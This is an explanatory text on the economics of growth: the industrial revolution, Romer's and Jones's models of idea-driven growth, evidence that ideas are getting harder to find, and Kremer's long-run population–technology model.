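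In the imaginary village where the harvest doubled to 20 sacks per person, population growth brought everyone back to 10. If parents had spent the extra grain on schooling instead and the population had stayed the same, everyone would have kept the 20 sacks, and the next improvement would have started from 20.

The best evidence for the theory is that families in rich countries did become smaller and schooling did spread as growth took hold. Whether new technology caused these changes is less certain. VoxEU's *Human capital formation during first industrial revolution* cites a study of nineteenth-century France by Raphaël Franck and Galor as support for a link between technology and skills. It also notes the conventional view, based on England and the United States, that early factories replaced skilled craftsmen with less skilled workers.

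England is the hardest case for the theory because it industrialised first, yet Kelly and colleagues report that average years of schooling rose little or not at all during the Industrial Revolution. Britain was not a leader in basic literacy either. Its mechanics learned as apprentices, so education in a broad sense mattered, but parents had not yet made the switch that Galor and Weil describe. The population was still growing fast, and Bouscasse and colleagues argue that this held down real wages until the early nineteenth century.

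The theory fits the evidence better after about 1870, when British families began to shrink and the state expanded schooling. But smaller families may have sped up the escape from stagnation without being essential to it, because population growth in England responded only weakly to income.

### Why inventions kept coming

Mokyr's main contribution concerns the other condition, a continuing supply of improvements. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2025) gave him half of that year's economics prize for identifying what growth through technological progress requires. The other half went to Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt for their theory of creative destruction, in which better products replace older ones.

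Mokyr divides useful knowledge into two kinds. Prescriptive knowledge is knowing how to make something work, as in a recipe or a technical drawing. Propositional knowledge is knowing why it works, as in a law of physics. Before the Industrial Revolution, craftsmen had plenty of prescriptive knowledge but very little propositional knowledge. They could improve a method by trial and error, but they could not tell which changes were worth trying, so some spent years trying to turn other metals into gold or build machines that would run forever.

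Steelmaking shows why it helped to understand how a technique worked. In 1740, the clockmaker Benjamin Huntsman found a way to make high-quality steel by melting it in clay crucibles. Competitors in Sheffield soon copied him, but French manufacturers could not make consistently good steel even with strong government support. Furnace workers learned much of the method on the job and could not easily write it down. Later steelmakers understood that oxygen removes carbon from molten pig iron, and that the amount of carbon left determines the metal's properties. They could then control the result and teach the method to people who had never worked in Sheffield.

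According to Mokyr, growth lasted because scientific discoveries led to better machines, which led to further discoveries. Some of the science behind the steam engine came before the engine itself. Seventeenth-century experimenters had shown that the atmosphere exerts pressure and that removing the air from a container creates a vacuum. Newcomen's engine filled a cylinder with steam and then cooled it, so that the steam condensed and left a partial vacuum. Atmospheric pressure then pushed the piston in. Engineers later improved the engine, and their success gave physicists something new to explain.

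Watchmaking is a less obvious example. Scientists who wanted a clock that would work at sea invented the balance spring, which made practical watches possible. England built a large watch industry on it, and watchmakers' tools and skills were later used to build textile machinery.

Historians have documented many such cases, but nobody has measured how much of Britain's growth depended on science. Allen's main counterexample is the spinning jenny. Hargreaves was illiterate, his machine used no new science, and his backer was a small farmer and cloth merchant. The best theorists of machinery in the late eighteenth century were French. Gaspard de Prony's 1790 textbook had a chapter on steam engines that was better than anything in English, yet Britain still built the better engines.

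Kelly, Mokyr and their colleagues accept that formal engineering science did not have its full practical effect until after about 1850. Science is therefore a weak explanation for Britain's early lead. It explains much better why growth continued after craftsmen had made the easier improvements, and why it spread to other countries, since French and German engineers could read the same physics as British ones.

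Mokyr adds that society must tolerate change, because new machines hurt people as well as helping them. Spinning was a major source of income for poor rural families, and Allen calls the hand spinners' loss of work the first case of mass unemployment caused by technology. Protesters rioted and burned spinning jennies in the 1770s and 1780s, but the machines still spread. In Mokyr's view, the Enlightenment made people more willing to accept change, and Parliament gave rival interests a place to bargain, which made it harder for privileged groups to block new methods. This is plausible but hard to test, because Britain differed from its neighbours in many other ways.

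Knowing why something works can also make people more willing to accept it. In the nineteenth century, the Hungarian doctor Ignaz Semmelweis found that far fewer mothers died when hospital staff washed their hands. He could not explain why, because he did not know about the bacteria that caused the deaths. The Nobel Prize background paper suggests that other doctors might have adopted handwashing sooner if he could have proved that the bacteria existed.

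## How do new ideas keep an economy growing?

Mokyr's history explains how inventions could keep coming, but not how fast they can make an economy grow. The speed depends on who pays for research and on whether each discovery makes the next one easier or harder. Solow's model doesn't address either question. Improvements in it arrive by chance, as when one of the tailors happens to find a better way to cut cloth. In 1990, the American economist Paul Romer published a model in which firms look for improvements because they expect to profit from them. He shared the 2018 economics prize for this work.

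### Why ideas differ from objects

In *Endogenous Technological Change*, Romer (1990) starts from the fact that ideas are non-rival, meaning that any number of people can use the same idea at once. He imagines a firm whose engineers spend 10,000 hours designing a 20-megabyte hard disk. The firm then builds a factory and hires 100 workers, who make 100,000 disks a year.

| Engineering hours | Factories | Workers | Disks per year | Total storage (megabytes) |
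|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 100 | 100,000 of 20 MB | 2 million |
| 10,000 | 2 | 200 | 200,000 of 20 MB | 4 million |
| 20,000 | 2 | 200 | 200,000 of 30 MB | 6 million |

To double its output, the firm needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but both factories can use the same design. If it also doubles the engineering work and gets a better disk, output triples. Economists say there are increasing returns to scale when doubling every input more than doubles output.

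People can share a design in a way that they cannot share a skill. A person who can add can solve only so many problems in a day, and teaching a second person to add takes as much work as teaching the first. A skill is also lost when its owner dies, while a theorem or a piece of software can outlive its author. A society can therefore keep accumulating ideas without limit, but the skills each person can learn are limited by their lifespan.

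In Romer's model, a new idea is a design for a new kind of machine. New ideas avoid diminishing returns to capital because Romer's formula applies those returns to each kind of machine separately. With eighty identical sewing machines, the ten tailors could make only twice as many coats as with ten. With ten machines of each of eight kinds, the formula gives eight times the original output. This is a generous estimate, because it assumes that a new kind of machine never competes with the old ones.

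### Why firms pay for research

Firms that pay to develop non-rival ideas can struggle to recover their costs. Suppose a disk costs $100 to make and its design cost $1 million. If other firms can copy the design freely, competition pushes the price down to $100, which covers the wages, the materials and the factory, but not the design. If a patent lets the inventor charge $105 instead, sales of 100,000 disks a year bring in an extra $500,000, enough to recover the cost of the design in two years.

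Earlier economists avoided this problem by assuming that nobody did research for profit. Solow treated technology as something every firm could use for free, and Kenneth Arrow treated it as a by-product of making capital goods. In Romer's model, inventors receive patents that shield them from competition. These patents last forever, but the argument holds as long as inventors get enough protection to repay the cost of their research.

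Patents protect only part of an idea's value. Other firms cannot legally sell the patented disk, but their engineers can read the patent and use what they learn to design something else. The inventor earns nothing from this. Users also gain more from a new machine than its inventor can charge them. For both reasons, Romer concluded that private firms do too little research, and that a government could raise growth by subsidising it.

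New products never replace old ones in Romer's model, so it leaves out much of what happens in real markets. More than a tenth of US companies close every year and about as many open, according to the Nobel Prize background paper. In 1992, Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt published a model in which growth comes from this turnover. Firms compete to make the best product, and the one that succeeds holds a patent and earns monopoly profits until another firm patents something better and takes its place.

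Firms do research for the chance to lead the market, but the more research they all do, the sooner any leader can expect to be replaced. If leaders usually lasted twenty years, many firms would spend heavily on trying to replace them. Their success might cut the average lead to ten years, which would make further research less attractive. Research settles at the level where its expected profit just covers its cost, and that level determines how fast the economy grows.

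Aghion and Howitt found that the amount firms spend on research can be too low or too high. Suppose a firm earns $100 million a year from the best battery on the market. A rival invents one that is 5 percent better, wins all the customers and earns the $100 million instead. Most of that money is a transfer from the old leader, because customers have gained only a slightly better battery. Economists call this business stealing, and it can lead firms to spend more on research than the improvement is worth to society.

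Now suppose a third firm overtakes the rival five years later with a battery that builds on the rival's design. The rival's profits end, but its 5 percent improvement remains in every later battery. Firms ignore those later benefits when they decide how much to spend on research, so they may spend too little.

Romer's case for subsidies is therefore weaker in markets where new products mostly displace similar ones. Either of the two effects can be larger, depending on the market and period, so the theory alone cannot show whether a country should subsidise research more or less.

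### The idea production function

To get from research to growth, economists use an equation for the rate at which researchers find new ideas:

New ideas per year = δ × R × A^(1−β)

Here R is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and A is the stock of ideas found so far. The constant δ measures how productive researchers are. It is simplest to measure A so that productivity rises in proportion to it. Dividing both sides by A then gives the growth rate of productivity:

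Growth rate = δ × R ÷ A^β

The exponent β combines two effects of past discoveries. An engineer today can use a century of results that an equally educated engineer in 1900 did not have, which economists call standing on the shoulders of giants. But earlier engineers have already made many of the easier discoveries. If β is 0, the help from past ideas is so strong that a fixed number of researchers can raise productivity by the same percentage every year. If β is above 0, the percentage by which they raise it shrinks each year, and it shrinks faster when β is higher.

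| β | New ideas per researcher once the stock of ideas has doubled | Research effort then needed for the same growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times as many | the same |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as many | 1.4 times as much |
| 1 | the same number | 2 times as much |
| 3.1 | 0.23 times as many | 8.6 times as much |

If β is between 0 and 1, past discoveries still help researchers find new ideas, but not enough to keep the percentage growth rate constant.

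Romer set β to 0, so the growth rate in his model is δ × R. Doubling the number of researchers permanently doubles the growth rate. Lower interest rates also raise it, because firms pay for research now and earn the profits later. Trade raises it too, because two countries that combine their markets and ideas have more skilled people working from the same stock of knowledge. Research in the model requires educated people, so a large population is not enough for growth. If too few people are educated, nobody does research and the economy stagnates.

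Romer acknowledged that unbounded growth in his model depends on β being 0, and described such growth as "more like an assumption than a result". He defended the choice by arguing that recent history gave no sign of research opportunities running out.

### More researchers, but no faster growth

*R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995) showed that this assumption conflicts with the record of the industrial countries. If growth is proportional to the number of researchers, it should accelerate as that number rises. Suppose an economy grows at 2 percent a year and its number of researchers rises by 4 percent a year. After 35 years, it has about four times as many researchers and should be growing at about 8 percent a year.

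Growth in the United States rose only slightly even though the number of researchers increased greatly. Jones (2002), *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, reports that the share of American workers in research and development (R&D) roughly tripled between 1950 and 1993. The number of researchers rose even more because the workforce was also growing. Income per person grew by 1.95 percent a year from 1950 to 1994, compared with 1.75 percent from 1870 to 1929.

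Jones's solution was to keep most of Romer's model but let β be greater than 0. More researchers then raise growth, but the rising stock of ideas pulls it down again. Growth is steady only when these two forces balance, and the long-run growth rate follows in three steps:

1. The growth rate is δ × R ÷ A^β, so it stays constant only if R and A^β grow equally fast.
2. When A grows by 1 percent, A^β grows by about β percent. A^β therefore grows β times as fast as A.
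3. Research effort must then also grow β times as fast as A, which gives:

Long-run productivity growth = growth of research effort ÷ β

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) puts the exponent 1−β at −2.1 for the US economy, as reported in *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas* (Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira, 2024). That makes β 3.1, and productivity growth equals the growth rate of research effort divided by β. If research effort grows by 4 percent a year, productivity grows by about 1.3 percent a year, and if research effort grows by 1 percent, productivity grows by about 0.3 percent.

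Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. "Endogenous" means that the model explains technology through the work of researchers instead of taking it as given. It is only "semi" endogenous because the long-run growth rate still depends on population growth, which the model usually does take as given. In fully endogenous models, like Romer's, a change in research spending can permanently change the growth rate.

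Population matters because the other ways to increase research effort eventually run out. A country can raise the share of its workers who do research and the share of their lives they spend in education, but both shares have limits. Once they stop rising, research effort can grow only as fast as the number of people. The relevant population is that of all the countries producing and sharing ideas, so the theory does not predict that Singapore's growth depends on its own birth rate.

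The limits can take a long time to matter. In his 2022 review, Jones roughly estimated the sources of the 2 percent annual growth in US income per person since the 1950s. He attributed about 0.7 percentage points to the rising share of people in research and only 0.3 to population growth. Most of the rest came from more schooling, more women in paid work and fewer barriers to talented people. These changes could all raise growth for decades, but not forever.

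### What a burst of research can do

Suppose the economy in the example has settled at 1.3 percent growth, with research effort rising by 4 percent a year. The government then doubles the number of researchers overnight, and their number keeps rising by 4 percent a year after that.

In Romer's model, growth would be twice as fast from then on, and would keep accelerating as the number of researchers rose. With β at 3.1, growth also doubles at first, to 2.6 percent. But A^β now grows by 8 percent a year while research effort grows by 4, so growth starts to fall. It is halfway back to 1.3 percent after about ten years. In the long run, productivity is about 25 percent higher than it would otherwise be, but it grows at the same rate as before.

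With a smaller β, the same policy keeps growth higher for much longer. Jones calculates how long growth would take to fall halfway back to a long-run rate of 1 percent a year after jumping to 2 percent. It would take 14 years if β is 3, but 203 years if β is 0.2. In practice, an economy with such a small β would be hard to distinguish from the one in Romer's model.

If research effort stops growing in the model, productivity growth slows. With β at 3.1 and a starting rate of 1.3 percent, growth falls to half that rate in 25 years and a quarter of it in 75 years. Productivity keeps rising, but each doubling takes far longer than the last.

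Growth does not have to return smoothly to its long-run rate. Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues (2026), in *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*, add the assumption that old knowledge becomes obsolete. If the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough, a period of rapid discovery can leave researchers unable to replace knowledge as it becomes obsolete. The stock of knowledge then shrinks, which makes discovery easier, and the cycle begins again. They chose the parameter values that produce these cycles as a theoretical stress test, so the result shows only that such cycles are possible in theory.

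### Can more products solve the problem?

Other economists accepted Jones's evidence but not his conclusion that growth depends on population. Young's *Growth without Scale Effects* and several later papers proposed that a larger economy spreads its researchers over more products.

In a hypothetical economy, 1,000 researchers work on ten products. Each product has a hundred researchers, who improve it by 2 percent a year. The population then doubles, and the economy has 2,000 researchers and twenty products. Each product still has a hundred researchers and still improves by 2 percent a year. As in the American data, the number of researchers has risen without any change in growth, even though β is 0 for each product.

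In *Growth*, Jones (1998) compared the three types of model. They differ most in what a government can achieve and in what happens when the population stops growing.

| Model | Long-run growth depends on | Effect of permanently moving more workers into research | Growth with a constant population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romer's | the number of researchers | permanently faster growth | continues at a steady rate |
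| Semi-endogenous | the growth of research effort | higher income, but no lasting change in growth | fades towards zero |
| More products | the number of researchers per product | permanently faster growth | continues at a steady rate |

Jones's main criticism of the third type of model is that the number of products must grow exactly in step with the population. If the population doubles but the number of products rises by only half, each product gets 133 researchers and improves by about 2.7 percent a year. Growth would keep accelerating as the population grew, which is the problem these models were supposed to solve. If the number of products triples instead, each gets 67 researchers and improves by only 1.3 percent a year. As this continues, the improvement of individual products fades, leaving only the benefit of having more products, which depends on population growth, as in Jones's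 own model.

There is some evidence for the product models. Almeida and colleagues describe a 2015 study in which James Ang and Jakob Madsen used data on 26 countries from 1870 to 2010 and estimated 1−β at 0.98. Since this put β close to 0, they concluded that the growth in product variety had cancelled the effect of having more researchers. However, this line of research uses population as a stand-in for the number of products, which comes close to assuming the disputed point that the two move together.

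A more direct test is whether research on a single product gets harder. Jones cites Bloom and colleagues, who studied computer chips, crops and medicine and found that it does (β above 0) almost everywhere they looked. If those measurements are right, spreading researchers over more products cannot keep growth steady by itself.

They also depend on the assumption that a given percentage increase in ideas always produces the same increase in productivity. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) questions this assumption. If weaker competition or new regulations made it harder for firms to turn ideas into output, productivity growth could be lower than expected even though researchers were finding ideas as easily as before.

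Jones's model also needs a special assumption. For any economy to grow at a steady percentage rate, something in it has to grow in proportion to its own size. In Romer's model that is the stock of ideas, and in Jones's it is the population. Jones argues that living things do multiply in proportion to their numbers, whereas there is no similar reason to expect β to be exactly 0. This is a good argument for the form of the equation, but it does not guarantee that people will have enough children to keep the population growing.

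### When researchers duplicate each other's work

So far, twice as many researchers have meant twice as many new ideas from the same starting point. In practice, ten laboratories may all be looking for the same drug, and once one of them finds it, much of the others' work is wasted. Economists call this stepping on toes. They allow for it by giving research effort an exponent, λ:

New ideas per year = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

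If λ is 1, researchers don't duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.75, doubling the number of researchers produces only 68 percent more ideas per year. A λ above 1 would mean researchers make each other more productive, for example by sharing results. Long-run productivity growth becomes λ × growth of research effort ÷ β.

A λ of 0.75 does not change the earlier prediction of 1.3 percent growth, because the estimate of β falls by the same proportion. The value of 3.1 for β comes from comparing the growth of productivity with the growth of research effort, assuming that λ is 1. That comparison gives only the ratio of λ to β, so if λ is 0.75, β is about 2.3.

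Duplication does change how quickly extra research raises productivity. If the number of researchers suddenly doubles, growth at first rises by 68 percent with duplication, instead of 100 percent without it. Growth then takes about 16 years to fall halfway back, compared with ten years without duplication, and productivity still ends up about 25 percent higher. If AI suddenly added many automated researchers, duplication would make the first jump in growth smaller, even if the eventual gain was the same.

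## Does innovation depend on the number of human minds?

In the idea production function, more researchers find more ideas, but the American record does not prove that they do. US growth stayed near 2 percent a year while the number of researchers multiplied. This could be because ideas were getting harder to find or because extra researchers made little difference. To tell these explanations apart, economists have looked for events that added or removed researchers for reasons unrelated to how promising their field was.

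### Scientists who arrived and scientists who died

In April 1933, the new Nazi government ordered the dismissal of Jewish civil servants, including university professors. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013) traced the effect on American chemistry in *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*. Of 535 chemists at German and Austrian universities, 93 lost their posts by 1941, and 26 of them later worked in the United States. Chemistry suits this kind of study because chemists patent many of their inventions, whereas much of the émigré physicists' work was secret.

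The US patent office sorts inventions into classes, such as electrolysis. Chemists from German and Austrian universities held American patents in 166 of these classes. Those who emigrated to the United States had patents in 60 of them, and the other 106 served as a comparison. After 1933, patenting by US inventors rose 31 percent more in the émigrés' classes than in the others. The émigrés' own 157 patents over five decades were far too few to explain this difference.

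The émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to boom anyway. To check, Moser and colleagues repeated the analysis using the fields in which the dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, when they had no reason to plan for an American career. The estimate rose to 71 percent. This suggests that émigrés tended to end up in less promising fields, perhaps because of antisemitism. The chemical company Du Pont, for example, rejected the eminent biochemist Carl Neuberg because he "looked" too Jewish. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the estimates shrink when the analysis accounts for each field's earlier trend.

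The increase came from new inventors, most of whom had never patented in any of the 166 classes. Americans already working in these fields did not become more productive. This is good evidence that adding able researchers to a field produces more inventions there. It is weaker evidence about invention worldwide, because the new inventors might otherwise have invented something elsewhere, and the researchers who joined American chemistry departments were lost to German ones.

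A field also needs enough resources to support new researchers. Moser and colleagues cite George Borjas and Kirk Doran's study of Soviet mathematicians who emigrated to the United States. American mathematicians in the same fields published less after the émigrés arrived, possibly because both groups competed for a fixed amount of journal space.

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines the opposite case, the loss of researchers, using 452 leading life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. It compares the narrow subfields in which they had worked with similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive.

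After a star scientist's death, former collaborators published 20.7 percent fewer papers in the subfield. But scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6 percent more, which fully offset the loss within five years. The number of outsiders' papers among the most cited 1 percent rose by about 38 percent, while the number of their less cited papers barely changed. Many of these authors came from other fields and did not build on the star's work. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge the stars. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that stars had used their influence over grants or journals to keep rivals out.

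A field can therefore lose an exceptional scientist without slowing down, as long as many others can step in. The total number of scientists still matters, because the newcomers took time away from whatever they would otherwise have studied.

### Inventors who never started

Many people who could become inventors never do. *Who becomes an inventor in America?* (Bell, Chetty and colleagues, 2017) linked patent and tax records for 1.2 million inventors. Children from the richest 1 percent of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes. The gaps by race and gender were similarly large. Early test scores explained relatively little of these differences, while contact with inventors during childhood mattered a good deal. Bell and colleagues conclude that giving more girls, minorities and children from poorer families such contact may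 do more for innovation than cutting taxes.

A country could therefore have many more inventors without having more people. The extra inventors might be less productive than current ones, so it is less clear how many more inventions they would produce.

### More researchers for the same progress

These studies make it unlikely that extra researchers achieve nothing, so the steady growth of the US economy needs another explanation. Bloom and colleagues calculated research productivity as the growth rate of productivity divided by the number of researchers. To estimate that number, they divided research spending by the average earnings of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired.

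By this measure, US research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the early twenty-first century, while TFP growth fell by a little less than half. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41, or about 5 percent a year. At that rate, research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant.

National totals could be misleading if the extra researchers were spread across more products, so Bloom and colleagues also studied individual products. The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years for nearly half a century. By 2014, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

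These measurements also give an estimate of β, which is how much harder ideas get to find as A rises. In the idea production function, research productivity (growth per researcher) is δ ÷ A^β, so it falls β times as fast as A rises. For chips, A rose by about 35 percent a year and research productivity fell by 6.8 percent, so β is 6.8 ÷ 35, or about 0.2. For the whole economy, A rose by about 1.5 percent a year and research productivity fell by about 5 percent, so β is above 3.

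The figures below come from the 2017 version of the study. The published version lowered β for the economy from 3.4 to 3.1. Where two figures are given, they use different measures of research effort.

| What researchers were improving | Period | Change in research productivity per year | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 |
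| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −9.9% or −6.2% | 7.2 or 4.5 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | −7.3% or −4.4% | 6.3 or 3.8 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | −6.1% or −3.3% | 6.8 or 3.7 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | −3.4% or +1.3% | 2.5 or −0.9 |
| Number of new drugs | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | – |
| Survival from cancer | 1975–2006 | −0.6% or −5.7% | – |
| Deaths from heart disease | 1968–2011 | −3.7% or −7.2% | – |

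Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, even though chips have a much lower β. With β at 0.2, each doubling of the number of transistors on a chip requires only about 15 percent more researchers than the previous one. But the industry went through about 21 doublings in 43 years, so these increases compounded to roughly an 18-fold rise. Chipmakers could afford the extra researchers because so many other industries wanted better chips.

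Progress in farming was much slower. Yields of the four crops roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, and research effort grew quickly over much of that time. Cotton is the exception in the table, because its research productivity rose if crop protection research is counted.

The medical results are less certain. According to Bloom and colleagues' online appendix (2019), drug companies' research effort rose ninefold after 1970, while the number of new drugs approved each year showed very little trend. But this count gives a minor drug the same weight as a major breakthrough. For cancer, the result depends on whether research effort is measured by scientific publications or clinical trials.

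Bloom and colleagues also found falling research productivity in more than 85 percent of the publicly traded US firms they studied. Boeing and Hünermund (2020) found the same pattern among firms in China and Germany, so the cause is unlikely to be unique to the United States.

### Are the ideas themselves harder to find?

Part of the measured fall depends on how economists count researchers. As more people go to university, the average graduate may become less talented, so graduates' average pay would rise more slowly than pay for a given level of talent. The calculation would then overstate the number of researchers in recent years. When Bloom and colleagues allowed for this in their appendix, β for the economy fell to 2.5, while β for chips stayed at 0.2.

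A similar problem arises if less talented people move into research as it expands. Fort and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ekerdt and Wu that found this can temporarily lower average research productivity, even if each person is as good at finding ideas as before.

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short commentary on the study, raises another objection by asking why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. If a field's corn yield rises by two bushels per acre every year, its percentage growth falls even though the yearly gain stays the same. Each researcher in 2014 added roughly 100,000 times as many transistors to a chip as one in the early 1970s, yet research productivity fell by Bloom and colleagues' percentage-based measure. They accept that a more accurate title for their paper would be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?", which is still the right question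 for anyone trying to predict growth rates.

The most serious recent challenge is whether ideas still turn into growth. Fort and colleagues used confidential census records to track the patents of all US firms with employees from 1977 to 2021. They found the same overall pattern as Bloom and colleagues, with R&D tripling while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat. But patents per dollar of R&D rose. In the late 1970s, a firm that spent 10 percent more on research later got about 2.6 percent more patents, and by the 2010s it got about 4.8 percent more.

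Firms that added patents also grew faster, and this link did not weaken over the period. But the part of firms' growth not associated with their own patents fell, especially after 2002. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may now benefit less from each other's ideas. If so, part of the high β for the economy comes from something other than ideas running out.

Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, though, and companies may have become keener to patent small improvements. Fort and colleagues tried to allow for this by counting citations and breakthrough patents, and got similar results. Their estimates show only that research spending and patents rise together, so something else might cause both.

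For chips and crops, Bloom and colleagues measured transistors and harvests rather than sales. Weaker competition or fewer benefits from other firms' ideas might lower a company's sales growth, but they would not so easily explain the results for crops, or why doubling the number of transistors now takes 18 times as much research. Ideas seem to have become harder to find for many individual products. The economy-wide figure of 3.1 is less reliable, because it also includes any change in how well firms use ideas.

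Other estimates point to a different cause. According to Almeida and colleagues, Klüppel and Knott estimated in 2023 that β is between about −0.24 and −0.02, which would mean that past ideas make new ones slightly easier to find. They also estimated λ, the exponent on research effort, at −0.1. Taken literally, this estimate means that doubling the number of researchers would reduce the number of new ideas by about 7 percent. Klüppel and Knott blame the way firms organise research, including their growing reliance on universities. A negative λ is hard to reconcile with the émigré chemists, who brought more inventors and more inventions to their fields, but it could still describe firms that spend more on badly run research.

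Bloom and colleagues mention two other possible causes. Established firms may be doing more "defensive" research to protect their market position, or the United States may be spending too little on basic science. Better policy could reverse either of these, but it could not let researchers make the same discoveries again.

### Growth that cannot last

Fernald and Jones (2014), in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, attribute more than three quarters of US growth since 1950 to more education and a rising share of workers in research.

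The number of researchers grew by about 4.2 percent a year, and the stock of ideas by about 1.6 percent. Dividing the second rate by the first gives 0.38, so Fernald and Jones credit each 1 percent increase in researchers with a 0.38 percent increase in productivity. Population growth of 1 percent a year would account for only about a quarter of the growth in researchers. The rest comes from the rising share of people who do research.

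Estimates of each source's contribution to growth vary. Jones's 2002 study attributed 50 percent of US growth between 1950 and 1993 to the rising share of researchers worldwide, 30 percent to education, and 10 to 15 percent to population growth. His 2022 review, which counts more sources of growth, attributed only about a third to the research share. In both studies, population growth accounts for only a small part of past growth.

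The other sources of growth have limits. If 1 percent of workers are researchers and that share rises by 3 percent a year, every worker will be a researcher in about 156 years. Fernald and Jones note that schooling has already been growing more slowly among recent generations. With population growth of 1 percent a year as the only remaining source, income per person would grow by about 0.3 percent a year and take about 230 years to double.

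This slowdown could be a long way off. Fernald and Jones expect the rise of China, India and other emerging economies to keep the number of researchers worldwide growing rapidly for perhaps a few more decades. Jones adds that many talented people have missed the chance to do research because they grew up in poor countries or faced barriers as women.

These calculations assume that research effort drives productivity, so they are not evidence that it does. They show how much of past growth would be temporary if the theory is right. If TFP also rose for other reasons, such as better management, the growth of research explains less of past growth, and slower growth in research would matter less.

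### If the population shrinks

The theory predicts that growth fades if the population stays constant, though ideas keep accumulating, and that the stock of ideas stops growing if the population shrinks. Almeida and colleagues report Jones's calculation that if the world's population fell by 1 percent a year, economic growth would drop to zero in between 85 and 250 years. They quote his description of the result, "living standards stagnate for a population that vanishes".

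This happens because a shrinking population can only ever do a limited amount of research. Suppose a constant share of people are researchers and the population falls by 1 percent a year. All the research they will ever do then adds up to about 100 times what they do this year. If the population stayed constant instead, the total would grow without limit.

From the idea production function, the final level of A compared with today's is:

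Final A ÷ current A = (1 + β × g ÷ n)^(1/β)

Here g is the current growth rate of productivity and n is the rate at which the population shrinks. If β is 3.1, g is 1.3 percent and n is 1 percent, the bracket is about 5, and productivity levels off at about 1.7 times today's level. Annual productivity growth falls below 0.2 percent after about 75 years.

Moving more people into research would raise this ceiling but not remove it. If the share of people in research doubled immediately and stayed there, productivity would end up about twice as high as today instead of 1.7 times. Even if β were 0, as in Romer's model, productivity would stop growing at about 3.7 times today's level. The ceiling therefore exists whether or not ideas get harder to find, as long as the population keeps shrinking and people remain essential to research.

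The calculation also assumes that the decline continues for centuries. If the population stabilized at a lower level, ideas would keep accumulating, though more slowly than if it were larger.

### Only source or scarce input?

Population alone is a poor guide to how inventive a country will be. England had far fewer people than China, yet it industrialised first. The economist Michael Kremer has argued that over much longer periods, larger populations made faster technical progress, but there are many exceptions.

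The usual reply is that only some people are in a position to invent. To invent, people need education, access to what others have discovered, and some way to benefit from their work. French steelmakers, for example, could not learn from Sheffield's furnace workers.

If we explain every uninventive country by saying it lacked the right kind of minds, no evidence could count against the claim that innovation depends on the number of minds. A fairer test holds institutions constant and changes only the number of researchers. The émigré study comes close, because every field in it operated under the same American laws. More people entered the émigrés' fields, and invention in those fields increased.

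Researchers also depend on equipment. Fort and colleagues cite recent work that treats the two as complements, so a shortage of laboratory equipment makes each researcher less productive. Bloom and colleagues' measure of research effort already includes equipment because it starts from total spending. Some of the extra "researchers" in their figures are therefore machines and software.

Still, computers have not yet made researchers much less important. Bloom and colleagues found that their spending measure and the number of full-time US researchers followed very similar paths, even though computing became vastly cheaper. If machines had largely been replacing people in research, spending should have risen much faster than the number of researchers.

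Innovation therefore depends on schools, instruments and institutions that let people use what they know, as well as on human minds. The evidence suggests that people able to do research have been the scarce input so far. Other inputs became more plentiful as countries grew richer, but research continued to need more people. None of the studies can show that researchers have to be human, because they cover periods when people did almost all the research.

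## Did growth speed up through history, and why did that stop?

If more people find more ideas, and better technology lets the land feed more people, then population and technology should speed each other up. Kremer (1993) modeled this loop in *Population Growth and Technological Change* and tested the model on population estimates going back a million years.

In the simplest version, each person's chance of inventing something doesn't depend on how many other people there are, so twice as many people improve technology twice as fast. Population then grows until income per person falls back to its old level, as Malthus argued. In the imaginary village with a harvest of A × √N, population quadrupled when technology doubled, so population grew about twice as fast as technology.

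Suppose 100 million people live like this and improve their technology by 0.1 percent a year. Their population grows by 0.2 percent a year. When there are 200 million of them, technology improves by 0.2 percent a year and population grows by 0.4 percent. The population's growth rate is therefore proportional to its size.

Kremer applied this to the whole world because ideas spread between countries.

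### Kremer's two tests

The figures below come from Kremer's population data. The growth rates after 1600 follow from his population totals.

| Period | World population at the start | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000–10,000 BC | about 1 million | less than 0.001% |
| 10,000 BC–year 1 | 4 million | 0.04% |
| 1–1600 | 170 million | 0.07% |
| 1600–1800 | 545 million | 0.25% |
| 1800–1900 | 900 million | 0.6% |
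| 1900–1960 | 1.6 billion | 1.0% |
| 1960–1990 | 3.0 billion | 1.9% |

Across 37 periods, population grew about half a percentage point a year faster for each extra billion people alive. This relationship would not have appeared if technology had improved at a constant rate regardless of population.

Kremer's other test uses the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC, when melting ice raised the seas and cut several regions off from one another. He assumed that the regions started with similar technology and population density, so the larger ones had more potential inventors. By 1500, when Europeans had just reached the Americas, the larger regions were ahead.

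| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 | 4.9 | the most advanced |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | farming, cities and calendars |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.03 | hunting and gathering, with boomerangs and polished stone tools |
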